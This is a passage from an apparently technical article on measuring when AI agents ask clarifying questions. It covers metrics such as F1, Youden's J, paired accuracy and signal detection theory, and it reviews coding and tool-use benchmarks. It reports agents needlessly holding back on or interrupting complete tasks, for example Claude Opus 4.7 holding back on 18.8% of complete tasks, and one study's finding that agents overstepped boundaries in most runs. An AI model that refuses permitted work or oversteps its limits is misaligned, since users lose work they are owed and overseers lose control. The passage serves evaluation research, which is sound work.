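The agent that always asks and the sparing agent both score an F1 of 0.667, although the first interrupts every user with a complete request and the second interrupts none of them. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which doesn't include correct go-aheads, so the sparing agent gets no direct credit for proceeding without a question in all 100 runs on complete versions. J is 0 for the agent that always asks and 0.5 for the sparing one.

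F1 also depends on the share of tasks that are incomplete. If that share is *s*, an agent that always asks has a recall of 1 and a precision of *s*, so its F1 is 2*s* / (1 + *s*). With equal numbers of complete and incomplete tasks, this is 0.667. If 80% of the tasks are incomplete, it rises to 0.889, which is higher than the moderate agent's 0.812, assuming the moderate agent's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Accuracy also ranks the agent that always asks higher, at 80% compared with 74%. J stays at 0 for the agent that always asks and 0.6 for the moderate agent, because each of its two rates uses only one kind of task.

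The share of ambiguous questions varies this much in real datasets. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use three question-answering datasets in which 16%, 22% and 79% of the questions are ambiguous, so an agent that always asked would get an F1 of 0.28, 0.36 or 0.88. They measure selectivity by the gap between recall and false-positive rate instead of F1. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings, also warns that if most cases are positive, a model that readily answers "unsafe" can gain recall, accuracy and F1 without getting better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

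### Paired accuracy

An agent that behaves the same way on both versions of each task has a paired accuracy of zero, because it gets only one version of each pair right. An agent that always asks gets the complete versions wrong, and one that never asks gets the incomplete versions wrong. The agent described earlier, which asks before every email and never before a file conversion, also fails every pair, even though its behavior varies between tasks.

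An agent that asks at random can do a little better. Suppose it asks with probability *p* on every run, whatever the request says. It gets a pair right if it asks on the incomplete version, which has probability *p*, and doesn't ask on the complete one, which has probability 1 − *p*. Its expected paired accuracy is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) = ¼ − (*p* − ½)²

The squared term can't be negative, so the score peaks at 25% when *p* = ½. Liu and colleagues give the same limits for AgentAbstain, 0% for constant policies and 25% for a random one.

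The moderate agent has a range in the table because recall and the false-positive rate don't determine paired accuracy. It also depends on whether the 10 needless questions fall in the same pairs as the 70 needed ones. Here is one possibility:

| Moderate agent, 100 pairs | Asks on the complete version | Proceeds on the complete version |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks on the incomplete version** | 7 | 63 |
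| **Proceeds on the incomplete version** | 3 | 27 |

The agent's paired accuracy is 63%. It got 3 of the 100 pairs backwards, asking only when nothing was missing. J is the share of pairs it got right minus the share it got backwards, (63 − 3) / 100 = 0.6. The subtraction removes the benefit of luck. An agent that flips a coin on every run gets about 25 pairs right and 25 backwards, so its paired accuracy is about 25% but its J is about 0.

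If the agent attempts each version several times, the evaluator can score each pair by multiplying the share of incomplete-version runs in which the agent asks a question by the share of complete-version runs in which it doesn't. The evaluator then averages the scores across pairs. An agent that asks in three of five runs of the incomplete version and in none of five runs of the complete version scores 0.6 for that pair.

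Not all benchmarks define paired accuracy the same way. AgentAbstain accepts refusals on the altered version of a task. If the task involves changing something, such as sending an email, it also requires the agent to carry out the necessary actions on the original version. An agent could therefore fail a pair without asking an unnecessary question, so AgentAbstain's scores aren't comparable with a count based only on questions.

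Paired accuracy also doesn't show which mistake an agent makes, though most users would soon notice the difference. The sparing agent gets 50% because it fails to ask on half the incomplete versions. An agent that asks on every incomplete version and on half the complete ones also gets 50%, and J is 0.5 for both.

### Sensitivity and readiness to ask

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a way to separate the two kinds of mistake. It treats each task as giving the agent some amount of evidence that something is missing, and the agent asks if the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how far apart the evidence from complete and incomplete tasks lies. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, so it measures readiness to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply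 the theory to models deciding whether to act. With asking as the response, their formulas are:

*d′* = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. The moderate agent therefore has a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of 0.38, where a positive *c* means that it is reluctant to ask. An eager agent with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% has the same *d′*, but its *c* is −0.38. The two agents tell complete tasks from incomplete ones equally well, and both have an accuracy of 80% and a J of 0.6, but the eager agent interrupts three times as many users who gave complete requests. Its F1 is still slightly higher, at 0.818 compared with 0.778 for the moderate agent.

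Dong and colleagues found a real case like this in When2Call, a test of when to call a tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of task, which equals (1 + J) / 2. The first model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the second called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A developer would want the first model to call the tool more often and the second to call it less often.

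Readiness may also be easier to change than sensitivity. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of four models to make them readier to act, then trained each model to imitate its altered copy. This moved the models' thresholds without a significant change in sensitivity. On other benchmarks, balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model was too reluctant at first, and tended to fall where it was already too ready. These models were deciding whether to act, so asking may not work the same way. But if an agent has a high *d′* and asks too much, a developer could reasonably try changing its instructions about asking before looking for a better model.

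An agent's *c* value on one benchmark is a poor guide to its value on another, because *c* depends on how obvious the gaps are and how readily the complete tasks prompt questions. Dong and colleagues compared models' thresholds on their own test with those on When2Call and found a correlation of almost exactly zero. Evaluators should compare *c* only between agents that did the same tasks.

The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of runs with a question and 1 to the number of runs. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. Applying it to both rates keeps it from shifting *c*, according to *FearCaut-Qwen*. With the correction, the sparing agent's *d′* is 2.58 on 100 pairs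 but would be 3.29 on 1,000 pairs with the same rates. A *d′* corrected in this way for a rate of 0% or 100% mostly reflects the size of the test, so the plain rates should always appear next to it.

This analysis does not require a language model to weigh evidence against a threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes signal detection theory as a framework for measuring performance, and explicitly not as a model of how language models think.

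### When agreement with people misleads

Some evaluations score an agent by how often it agrees with human labels. Pochampally's DelegationBench shows the risk of relying on that score alone. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ninety-six of them form 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the user can undo it, or whether other people will see the result. One pair proposes moving a meeting to 3 pm. The user asked for that move in the first version, but in the second asked the agent only to check the calendar and report any conflicts.

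Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after looking at the scenarios. If the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information, the rule asks for information. Otherwise, if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, it asks for permission. In every other case it acts. The rule agreed with the annotators' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, which was higher than eight of the ten models. Agreement across all ten ranged from 50.6% to 73.4%. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (18.8%), while the models' rate of acting moved in the intended direction in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs.

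The same mismatch appears among the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, but its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs that made a mistake more serious. Across the ten models, those that agreed more with the annotators tended to respond less to the changes (a rank correlation of −0.53), but ten models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The rule did so well partly because the annotators' votes for acting fell in only 20 of the 48 pairs. When both versions have the same label, a rule that gives the same answer twice can be right on both. Complete and incomplete versions of a task always have opposite right answers, so a rule that changed its answer in only 9 of 48 such pairs would get both versions right in at most 9 pairs and one version right in each of the other 39. Its accuracy would be at most 59.4%, and its paired accuracy at most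 18.8%, which is below the highest expected paired accuracy of a random policy.

A model can respond to a change and still make the wrong choice. When the user hadn't requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, but most annotators still favoured acting in 8 of those 12 cases. Some pairs were also faulty. Of the 24 that varied cost or reversibility, 13 changed something else too, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the faulty pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to a higher cost shrank from 41.7 to 12.0 percentage points.

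DelegationBench provides less evidence about missing facts because its pairs vary permission. It has 12 scenarios that lack a needed fact, and all ten models asked for information in all 600 runs on them. But these scenarios have no complete versions, and the models chose from a menu of four options that included "request information". In one scenario, the proposed action even had an empty field where the file name should have been.

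The menu matters because models ask less when they have to do the work. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios again as tasks with tools, always including an action for asking the user:

| Model | Asks when judging a proposed action | Asks when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

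The other six models also asked less. Flash-Lite went from asking the most often of the ten models to asking the second least. Several things changed at once, including the response format and whether the model saw a proposed action, so the experiment can't identify the cause. Even so, a multiple-choice test could greatly overstate both the false-positive rate and the recall the same model would have at work. Pochampally recommends reporting agreement, response within pairs and behaviour with tools separately, because a single combined score would hide differences like these.

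### From test scores to real requests

A paired test has as many incomplete tasks as complete ones. Real users may send many more complete requests. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 10% are incomplete, and behaves like the moderate agent:

- On the 100 incomplete requests, it asks 70 times.
- On the 900 complete requests, it asks 90 times.

More than half of its interruptions are now needless, although its precision in the test was 87.5%. In general, if a share *s* of real requests is incomplete,

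precision in use = *s* × recall / (*s* × recall + (1 − *s*) × false-positive rate)

which gives 43.8% here. For needed questions to outnumber needless ones, the false-positive rate would have to be below 7.8%. A rate of 10% sounds low, but it applies to nine times as many requests as the recall does.

The 10% share is an assumption, and a company should estimate its own figure from its users' requests. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same on real requests as on the test. The agent may ask fewer needless questions about short requests like "Run the tests" than about the complete versions in the test, and its rate of needless questions on unpaired controls would show whether it does.

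More needless questions than needed ones may still be a good bargain. If a missed question costs *M* and a needless one costs *N*, the expected cost per request is

*s* × (1 − recall) × *M* + (1 − *s*) × false-positive rate × *N*

Needed questions interrupt people too, so *M* should be the extra harm of guessing compared with asking. For 1,000 requests with 10% incomplete, the four agents cost:

| Agent | Cost of its mistakes |
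|---|---|
| Always asks | 900*N* |
| Never asks | 100*M* |
| Sparing | 50*M* |
| Moderate | 30*M* + 90*N* |

The sparing agent does best if a missed question is less than 4.5 times as bad as a needless one. Between 4.5 and 27 times, the moderate agent does best, and above 27 times, it is best to ask every time. The ratio is probably below 4.5 for someone who wants weather forecasts, but it could easily be above 27 for someone whose agent cancels flights.

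J has a built-in ratio because it treats a one-point fall in recall as exactly as bad as a one-point rise in the false-positive rate. If 10% of requests are incomplete, a missed question counts as nine times as bad as a needless one. That ratio may be reasonable for a coding agent, but a reader who prefers a different one can't apply it from J alone.

### How much the numbers could be off

An agent that asks no questions on 100 controls may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If its true rate were 3%, it would ask no questions on 100 independent controls about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the usual 95% upper limit is about 3%. For *n* controls without a question, the limit is roughly 3 / *n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such controls.

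The moderate agent asked 10 questions on 100 controls, which gives a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 17.4% for its rate of needless questions, using Wilson's method, which works well for small rates. At those rates, 900 complete requests would draw between 50 and 157 needless questions. The agent's recall could be between 60% and 78%.

Repeated runs help less than they seem to. If an agent always behaves the same way on a given task, five runs of 100 controls contain no more information than one. The evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole pairs, which means drawing 100 pairs at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, keeping all the runs of each pair together, and recalculating the score. After thousands of resamples, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Liu and colleagues resampled 10,000 times and got intervals of about 5.5 points either way for paired accuracy on 263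 pairs. Resampling doesn't work if the agent never asked on a complete version, because every resample also gives zero. The 3 / *n* limit is better then, with *n* as the number of controls, not runs.

To test whether an agent asks more often when something is missing, the evaluator needs only the pairs in which it behaved differently on the two versions. If the missing detail made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one in either direction. The probability is about 4% for a split of 8 to 1 and 12.5% for 6 to 1. The moderate agent's split of 63 to 3 leaves no real doubt that it asks more often when something is missing.

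The same test can compare two agents. Suppose one asks on 10 of 100 controls and the other on 4. If the 4 are all among the 10, the agents differ on 6 controls, where only the first agent asked, and the probability is about 3%. If there is no overlap, the split is 10 to 4 and the probability is 18%. The false-positive rates are the same in both cases, so a report also needs to give the overlap. For overall paired results, Liu and colleagues counted 35 pairs that only Gemini 3.1 Pro got right and 36 that only Claude Opus 4.7 did, and sensibly called it a tie.

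McNemar's test needs a single result for each version. With several runs of each version, the evaluator can instead take the difference between the two rates in each pair and compare the average difference with the averages produced by flipping the signs of some of the differences. Pochampally did this for groups of 12 pairs, which allow 4,096 combinations of signs. With 100 pairs there are too many combinations to try them all, but a random sample is enough.

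### A minimum report

No single score is enough. The following report is a proposal, filled in for the moderate agent, with the figures for permission, aim and task success invented:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | 100 pairs, one run per version; the model, the harness and the exact instruction about asking |
| Recall | 70 of 100 (60% to 78%) |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 100 (5.5% to 17.4%) |
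| Requests for permission on complete versions | 6 of 100 |
| Results by pair | 63 right, 7 asked on both, 27 asked on neither, 3 backwards |
| Youden's J | 0.60 |
| Incomplete runs with a question about the missing detail | 64 of 100 |
| Task success | 88 of 100 complete, 61 of 100 incomplete |
| Expected questions per 1,000 requests if 10% are incomplete | 70 needed, 90 needless |

The row about the missing detail is included because recall also counts questions about the wrong detail, such as "Celsius or Fahrenheit?" when the city is missing. F1 can be reported too if readers expect it, next to the F1 that an agent would get on the same tasks by always asking.

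The evaluator should also publish the result of every run, labelled by pair. Developers can then recalculate the totals for their own situation without running the agents again, for example if their users leave something out of 30% of requests, or if they consider a missed question 50 times as bad as a needless one.

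## What coding benchmarks with complete versions have found

In 2025, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave six models complete and incomplete versions of software issues from SWE-bench Verified and recorded whether each coding agent asked the user anything. The model that looked best on the incomplete issues, Llama 3.1 70B, also asked about almost all the complete ones. Under the instruction that most strongly encouraged questions, Llama asked on 94% of the incomplete issues and 93% of the complete ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked on 82% and 3%.

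### Six models and three instructions

All six models ran in OpenHands, a harness for coding agents. For each of 500 issues, the agent randomly received either the complete text or a vague summary, so each combination of model and instruction had about 250 issues in each form. Because an agent saw each issue in only one form, the test can measure recall and a false-positive rate but not paired accuracy. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the figures are a poor guide to today's agents, but they still show what complete versions add to a test.

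Each cell below gives Youden's J in percentage points, which is the share of incomplete issues on which the model asked a clarifying question minus the share of complete issues on which it did.

| Model | Mild encouragement to ask | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 − 8 = 48 | 58 − 10 = 48 | 82 − 3 = 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 − 0 = 19 | 91 − 24 = 67 | 90 − 36 = 54 |
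| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 34 − 6 = 28 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 − 30 = 39 | 17 − 8 = 9 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 − 46 = −3 | 91 − 95 = −4 | 94 − 93 = 1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

With strong encouragement, Llama ranks first on recall and Claude Sonnet 4 third, but on J, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first, at 79 points, and Llama second to last, at 1 point. With about 250 issues of each kind, a 1-point difference could easily be chance, so there is no evidence that Llama reacted to the missing information.

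If 10% of 1,000 real requests were incomplete and the agents behaved as they did in the test, Llama would ask 94 needed questions and 837 needless ones, while Claude would ask 82 needed and 27 needless. Llama would catch 12 more incomplete requests than Claude but ask 810 more needless questions. Anyone who accepts that trade-off should prefer an agent that always asks, which would catch the 6 incomplete requests Llama misses with only 63 more needless questions.

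Even when clarification was needed, Llama's questions may not have helped much. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a separate experiment that required every agent to ask questions, and Llama's drew out the least new information. A typical one was "Are there any existing workarounds?"

Qwen 3 Coder failed in the opposite way. It never asked a question under any of the three instructions, so its false-positive rate and recall were both zero. When it was required to ask in the other experiment, it averaged about six questions per issue, more than any other model, and its questions drew out the most information. It was evidently able to ask useful questions but didn't unless required to, at least in the first three turns, the only ones the researchers observed.

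The best model depends on the instruction. Claude Sonnet 3.5 leads with moderate encouragement to ask questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 leads with the other two instructions. When the encouragement went from moderate to strong, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often on incomplete issues and less often on complete ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no more of the needed questions after the same change, and its false-positive rate rose from 24% to 36%. Deepseek-v2 asked less the more the instructions encouraged it. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave for a particular company should therefore test it with that company's instructions.

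Claude Sonnet 4's 79 points are impressive, though some of them may be due to how little detail the summaries gave. Its 3% false-positive rate means that it asked questions on only about eight complete issues. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, since OpenAI later found faults in the benchmark, and reading all eight would have taken a few minutes.

### Newer models on data-science tasks

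In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 112 pairs of data-science tasks, in which the agent writes code that learns to make predictions from a table or a set of images. The incomplete version leaves unclear which column to predict in 51 pairs and omits how the predictions will be scored in the other 61.

The complete version of one task specifies a forecast of bicycle rentals and names the column `count`. In the incomplete version, that column is renamed `val_1`, an invented column `val_2` is added, and the instruction is to predict the "value". Another task is to spot cacti in aerial photographs. Its complete version names the scoring method, which rewards well-ranked probabilities. The incomplete version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure", so the agent can't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

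The agents, all in the OpenCode harness, could look through the data first. Then, before training any model, they had to write either one question of fewer than 50 words or "NONE". A permissive instruction stated only this choice. A conservative one added that the agent should ask only if it couldn't settle the matter from the request and the data, and that unnecessary questions would count against it.

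The cells in this table work the same way as before:

| Model | Unclear column, permissive | Unclear column, conservative | Unclear scoring, permissive | Unclear scoring, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 − 51 = 47 | 94 − 0 = 94 | 100 − 33 = 67 | 70 − 0 = 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 − 88 = 10 | 96 − 2 = 94 | 95 − 95 = 0 | 16 − 5 = 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 67 − 2 = 65 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
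| GPT-5.4 | 94 − 65 = 29 | 33 − 4 = 29 | 100 − 87 = 13 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 − 98 = 2 | 51 − 8 = 43 | 79 − 87 = −8 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

Under the permissive instruction, nearly every model appears to perform very well when judged only on the incomplete tasks. Three models asked for clarification on every task with unclear scoring, but their false-positive rates on the complete versions were 33%, 87% and 100%.

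The conservative instruction almost eliminated needless questions, but its effect on recall depended on which information was missing. Gemini 3 Flash asked questions on 2% of the complete column tasks, down from 88%, and its recall on column tasks barely changed. On the scoring tasks, its recall fell from 95% to 16%. GPT-5.4 stopped asking about scoring altogether, as Qwen 3 Coder had in the earlier test.

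Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no model managed both to ask when it should and to refrain when it shouldn't. That fits four of the models well but seems too harsh for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which, with the conservative instruction, asked on 94% and 70% of the incomplete tasks and on none of the complete ones. A larger test might still find some needless questions, because zero in 51 and 61 complete tasks is compatible with a true rate of around 5% or 6%.

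The difference between the two kinds of gap may arise because unclear columns are easier to spot. The scoring edit changes only a passage in the request, while the column edit also changes the data. In the bicycle task, ordinary columns such as `temp` and `humidity` become `f_01`, `f_02` and so on, and an agent might ask because the table looks odd. In runs where there was nobody to ask, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the unclear column in its reasoning 64% of the time, but no model explicitly mentioned the missing scoring method in any run. This explanation remains a guess because the two sets come from different source benchmarks, and the researchers warn against comparing the sizes of their effects.

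The study also used a language model to classify the questions that agents asked on complete tasks under the permissive instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about a matter of taste in 88% of its runs on the complete column tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked about something outside the permitted subjects, such as modelling advice, in 85% of its runs on the complete scoring tasks. Faulty controls explain very few of the questions, since the judge found a real gap in the task in at most 6% of any model's runs, or about 3 of the 51 column tasks.

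The test format probably raised these false-positive rates, because each agent had to write a question or "NONE" before it could start. An agent that only has an `ask_user` tool available may not consider asking at all, so Claude Haiku 4.5 might not interrupt every user in ordinary work. The comparison between models is more reliable, since all five faced the same choice.

The study's own combined score can also be misleading. It is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of complete tasks on which the agent didn't ask. An agent that always asks or never asks gets 0, as it should, but one that decides by flipping a coin gets 0.5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 on the column tasks under the permissive instruction, about what coin-flipping would score, although its J of 29 points shows that it did tell the tasks apart. GPT-5.4 Nano got 0.22 on the scoring tasks even though it asked more often when nothing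 was missing than when something was.

Rules about which questions an agent may ask can involve the same trade-off. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turns engineers' written briefs into design problems for a solver. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but the agent also asked 45 questions on fully stated tasks. The researchers then let it ask only about items it had marked as assumptions. This removed the 45 questions but lost three correct results, because the agent didn't ask about the items it had marked.

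### The same models in different harnesses

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, shows how much the software around a model, called a harness, affects the model's questions. Each of its 48 tasks, such as repairing a broken Python installation or scheduling a meeting, has one complete and six incomplete versions. The 20,160 runs cover five models in four harnesses, and the agents received no replies to their questions.

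The agents asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when context was missing and 4.9% when a constraint was missing. When the goal, context or constraint was worded ambiguously instead, the rates were 13.2%, 11.7% and 5.8%, respectively.

The study's tables give no overall rate of asking on the complete versions, although its 2,880 complete runs are enough to calculate one. The missing rate matters most for interpreting the low figures. If the agents also asked in 4% of complete runs, a rate of 4.9% with a constraint removed would mean that the removal made almost no difference. If they asked in only 1% of complete runs, the same 4.9% would mean that they noticed some of the removals.

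Across the six incomplete conditions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked clarifying questions in an average of 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% in OpenClaw, 9.5% in NanoBot and 10.7% in Codex. NullClaw's higher rate could mean that it helps models notice missing information or that it makes them ask whether or not anything is missing.

In another comparison from the study, agents in NullClaw asked in 6.3 percentage points more runs on complete versions than the average for the other three harnesses. Since a rate can't be below zero, NullClaw's agents must have asked in at least 6.3% of their complete runs, or about 46 of 720. On incomplete versions, the difference was 17.0 points. NullClaw's J (the asking rate on incomplete versions minus the rate on complete ones) is therefore 10.7 points higher than the others' average, so the extra questions didn't come only from a general habit of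 asking.

This advantage is about 20 points when the goal is missing but only about 4 when a constraint is missing. If 100 of 1,000 requests were incomplete, an agent in NullClaw would on average ask about 17 more needed questions than one in the other harnesses, but also about 57 more needless ones.

Some of those 57 might be requests for permission, which Huang and colleagues count together with requests for information. NullClaw confined its agents to the workspace and to permitted Python commands, which may have given them more reason to ask.

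The harness doesn't have the same effect on every model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of incomplete runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. If NullClaw is excluded, the average rates differ more between models than between harnesses. A developer who changes either the model or the harness therefore needs to run the complete versions again.

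### Estimating the value of an answer from complete runs

AM-Bench uses runs on complete tasks mainly to estimate how much agents would have gained from answers to their questions. If an agent asked a question during a run on an incomplete task, the estimate assigns that run the same agent's average result on the complete version.

When the goal was missing, the agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and 95% of those runs failed. If those failed runs had instead succeeded at the rate the same agents achieved on the matching complete tasks, about 80%, the overall success rate would have risen by about 24 percentage points, from 12.5% to 36.6%. Most of the gap to the 76.5% success rate on complete versions would remain, largely because the agents so seldom asked. When a constraint was missing, the same calculation raises the success rate only from zero to 3.2%.

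The estimate assumes that the answer supplies all the missing information, whatever the agent asked, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known this from the start. It also doesn't count any rule the agent broke before asking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

The estimate assumes that an agent that asks a question receives all the missing information. That looks reasonable for a task with one obvious gap. In Ambig-DS, where a language model did answer the questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.44 on the unclear-column tasks without an answer, 0.61 with one, and 0.63 on the complete versions. The assumption looks optimistic when the missing information is a constraint. An agent that asks where to save a file learns nothing about a ban on reading certain records, but the estimate treats it as though the user had mentioned the ban too.

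It also looks optimistic for very vague requests. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to question a simulated user about the summarised issues, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. These agents had to work out several missing facts, ask about each one and use the answers, and they could fail at any step.

### Complete versions as a ceiling on task success

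In that comparison, the complete versions show how well the agent does with all the information, and the evaluator measures how close it gets to that level by asking questions. This helps distinguish failures caused by missing facts from those caused by poor programming. If the agent fails the complete version too, better questions won't help much.

In Ambig-DS, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the complete column tasks, 0.32 on the incomplete ones and 0.52 on the incomplete ones when it could ask questions. Asking therefore recovered 0.20 of the 0.29 it had lost, or 69%. This is a fairer measure of what the questions achieved than the 85% of its complete-task score that it reached with them, because it had already reached 52% without asking.

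An agent can score higher on the incomplete version of a task, after receiving an answer, than on the complete version. In one Ambig-DS task, about predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.589 on the complete version and 0.609 on the incomplete version after an answer. Small differences like this are probably due to chance.

Three other studies of coding agents use complete versions as a ceiling: Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), *Ask or Assume?* (2026), and *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

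In one study, removing information from SWE-bench Verified issues cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. A small model trained to ask questions on the agent's behalf got it to 88% of the ceiling, as GPT-5 did, but asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue instead of GPT-5's 5.1. This spares users some questions when their requests are incomplete, but the result doesn't show whether the small model would ask nothing about a complete issue or still ask its usual three questions.

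*Ask or Assume?* separates detecting missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the success rate on incomplete issues from 61.2% to 69.4%, close to the level on complete ones. The system also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the system holds back when nothing is missing, because a task's complexity doesn't determine whether it is complete.

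Liu, Liu and colleagues tested eight leading models and found that their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when instructions were partial rather than complete. In these tasks the user doesn't know all the requirements, and the agent has to find them in the project. For example, one user asks the agent to retry failed payments without realising that many of them had already gone through. Asking that user a question wouldn't uncover the problem, so not asking is hardly a mistake. The researchers also compared 13 earlier benchmarks, only four of which ran the same tasks with full instructions.

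Other coding benchmarks measure different things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 task families in running software systems, and varies how clear the instruction is while keeping the environment the same. Its main result is that agents overstepped at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. An agent might avoid overstepping by asking a question or by choosing a safer action.

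*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) and *ClarEval* (2026) focus on how well models clarify ambiguous programming requests. One request in ClarEval is to "organize" some items. A good agent asks whether this means sorting them and in which order, while a weaker one first asks about the structure of the items. *CONTRA* (2026) introduces a method for choosing such questions and tests it on ClarifyCodeBench with four coding agents, each limited to five questions. For all four agents, it got the highest F1 of the methods compared. Choosing better questions helps when a request is ambiguous, but an agent given a clear request should not ask any.

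## What tool-use benchmarks with complete versions have found

AgentAbstain is a paired test of agents that use office, travel and banking tools. Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. No model got both versions right on more than 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models did so on fewer than half. These totals are a poor measure of clarifying questions, though, because most of the pairs test something else.

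### Missing details and ambiguous requests

Two of AgentAbstain's eight task groups are directly relevant to clarifying questions. In one, the request lacks a detail, such as which patient's record to send. In the other, the request is ambiguous, such as "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing.

For each model and group, Liu and colleagues report paired accuracy. They also report how often the model handled the altered version correctly among the pairs whose complete version it got right. Dividing paired accuracy by that share gives the model's success rate on the complete versions. Averaged over the 17 models, the results are:

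| | Missing detail | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|
| Paired accuracy | 51% | 39% |
| Highest | 69% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 53% (GLM-5) |
| Lowest | 34% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 19% (GPT-4o) |
| Complete version right | 81% | 83% |
| Altered version right, if the complete one was | 63% | 48% |

The agents succeeded on about four in five complete tasks in both groups, so most of the failed pairs were due to the altered versions. A vague verb was harder to notice than a missing name. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the difference most clearly. On the ambiguous pairs, it got about 97% of the complete versions right but held back from acting on only a third of the altered ones. On the pairs with a missing detail, it held back on three quarters of the altered versions.

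Individual runs fit this pattern. Several requests used ambiguous verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a draft or sending it, and "reconcile", which could mean writing a report or placing an order. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of the cases that Liu and colleagues describe. Claude Opus 4.7 saved a draft instead of sending it, which did no harm, but it might as easily have sent it.

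Each group has 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair moves a score by about three points, and the order of the models within a group is uncertain. Models with downloadable weights averaged 51% on missing details, the same as the proprietary models, and 42% on ambiguous requests, compared with 37% for the proprietary models. The proprietary models' overall lead comes from other groups, such as tool failures and risky actions.

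### Why agents fail the complete versions

An agent can fail a complete task by holding back or by doing the work badly. In one AgentAbstain task, a traveller gives a booking reference and wants to cancel. The tool that verifies travellers needs an internal number, which the agent can look up from the reference. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 passed the tool the reference instead of the number, got the error "Traveler not found" and gave up, although the user had given them enough information to complete the task.

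Another task shows the opposite failure. A record's status was "disputed", but two other fields showed that the dispute was over. Nine of eleven models carried on, as the test's designers intended, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped. Whether they were wrong to stop is debatable, since a careful assistant could reasonably mention the outdated status before acting on the record. A reviewer using the procedure proposed earlier might well reject this task as a control for that reason.

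Liu and colleagues report how often an agent held back on complete tasks for only three models:

| Model | Failed the complete version | Held back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.9% | 18.8% |

For these three, then, most failures on complete tasks were needless caution. The rates for the other 14 can be estimated, because the study gives every model's sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*). Rearranging the earlier formulas gives

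z(false-positive rate) = −*c* − *d′* / 2
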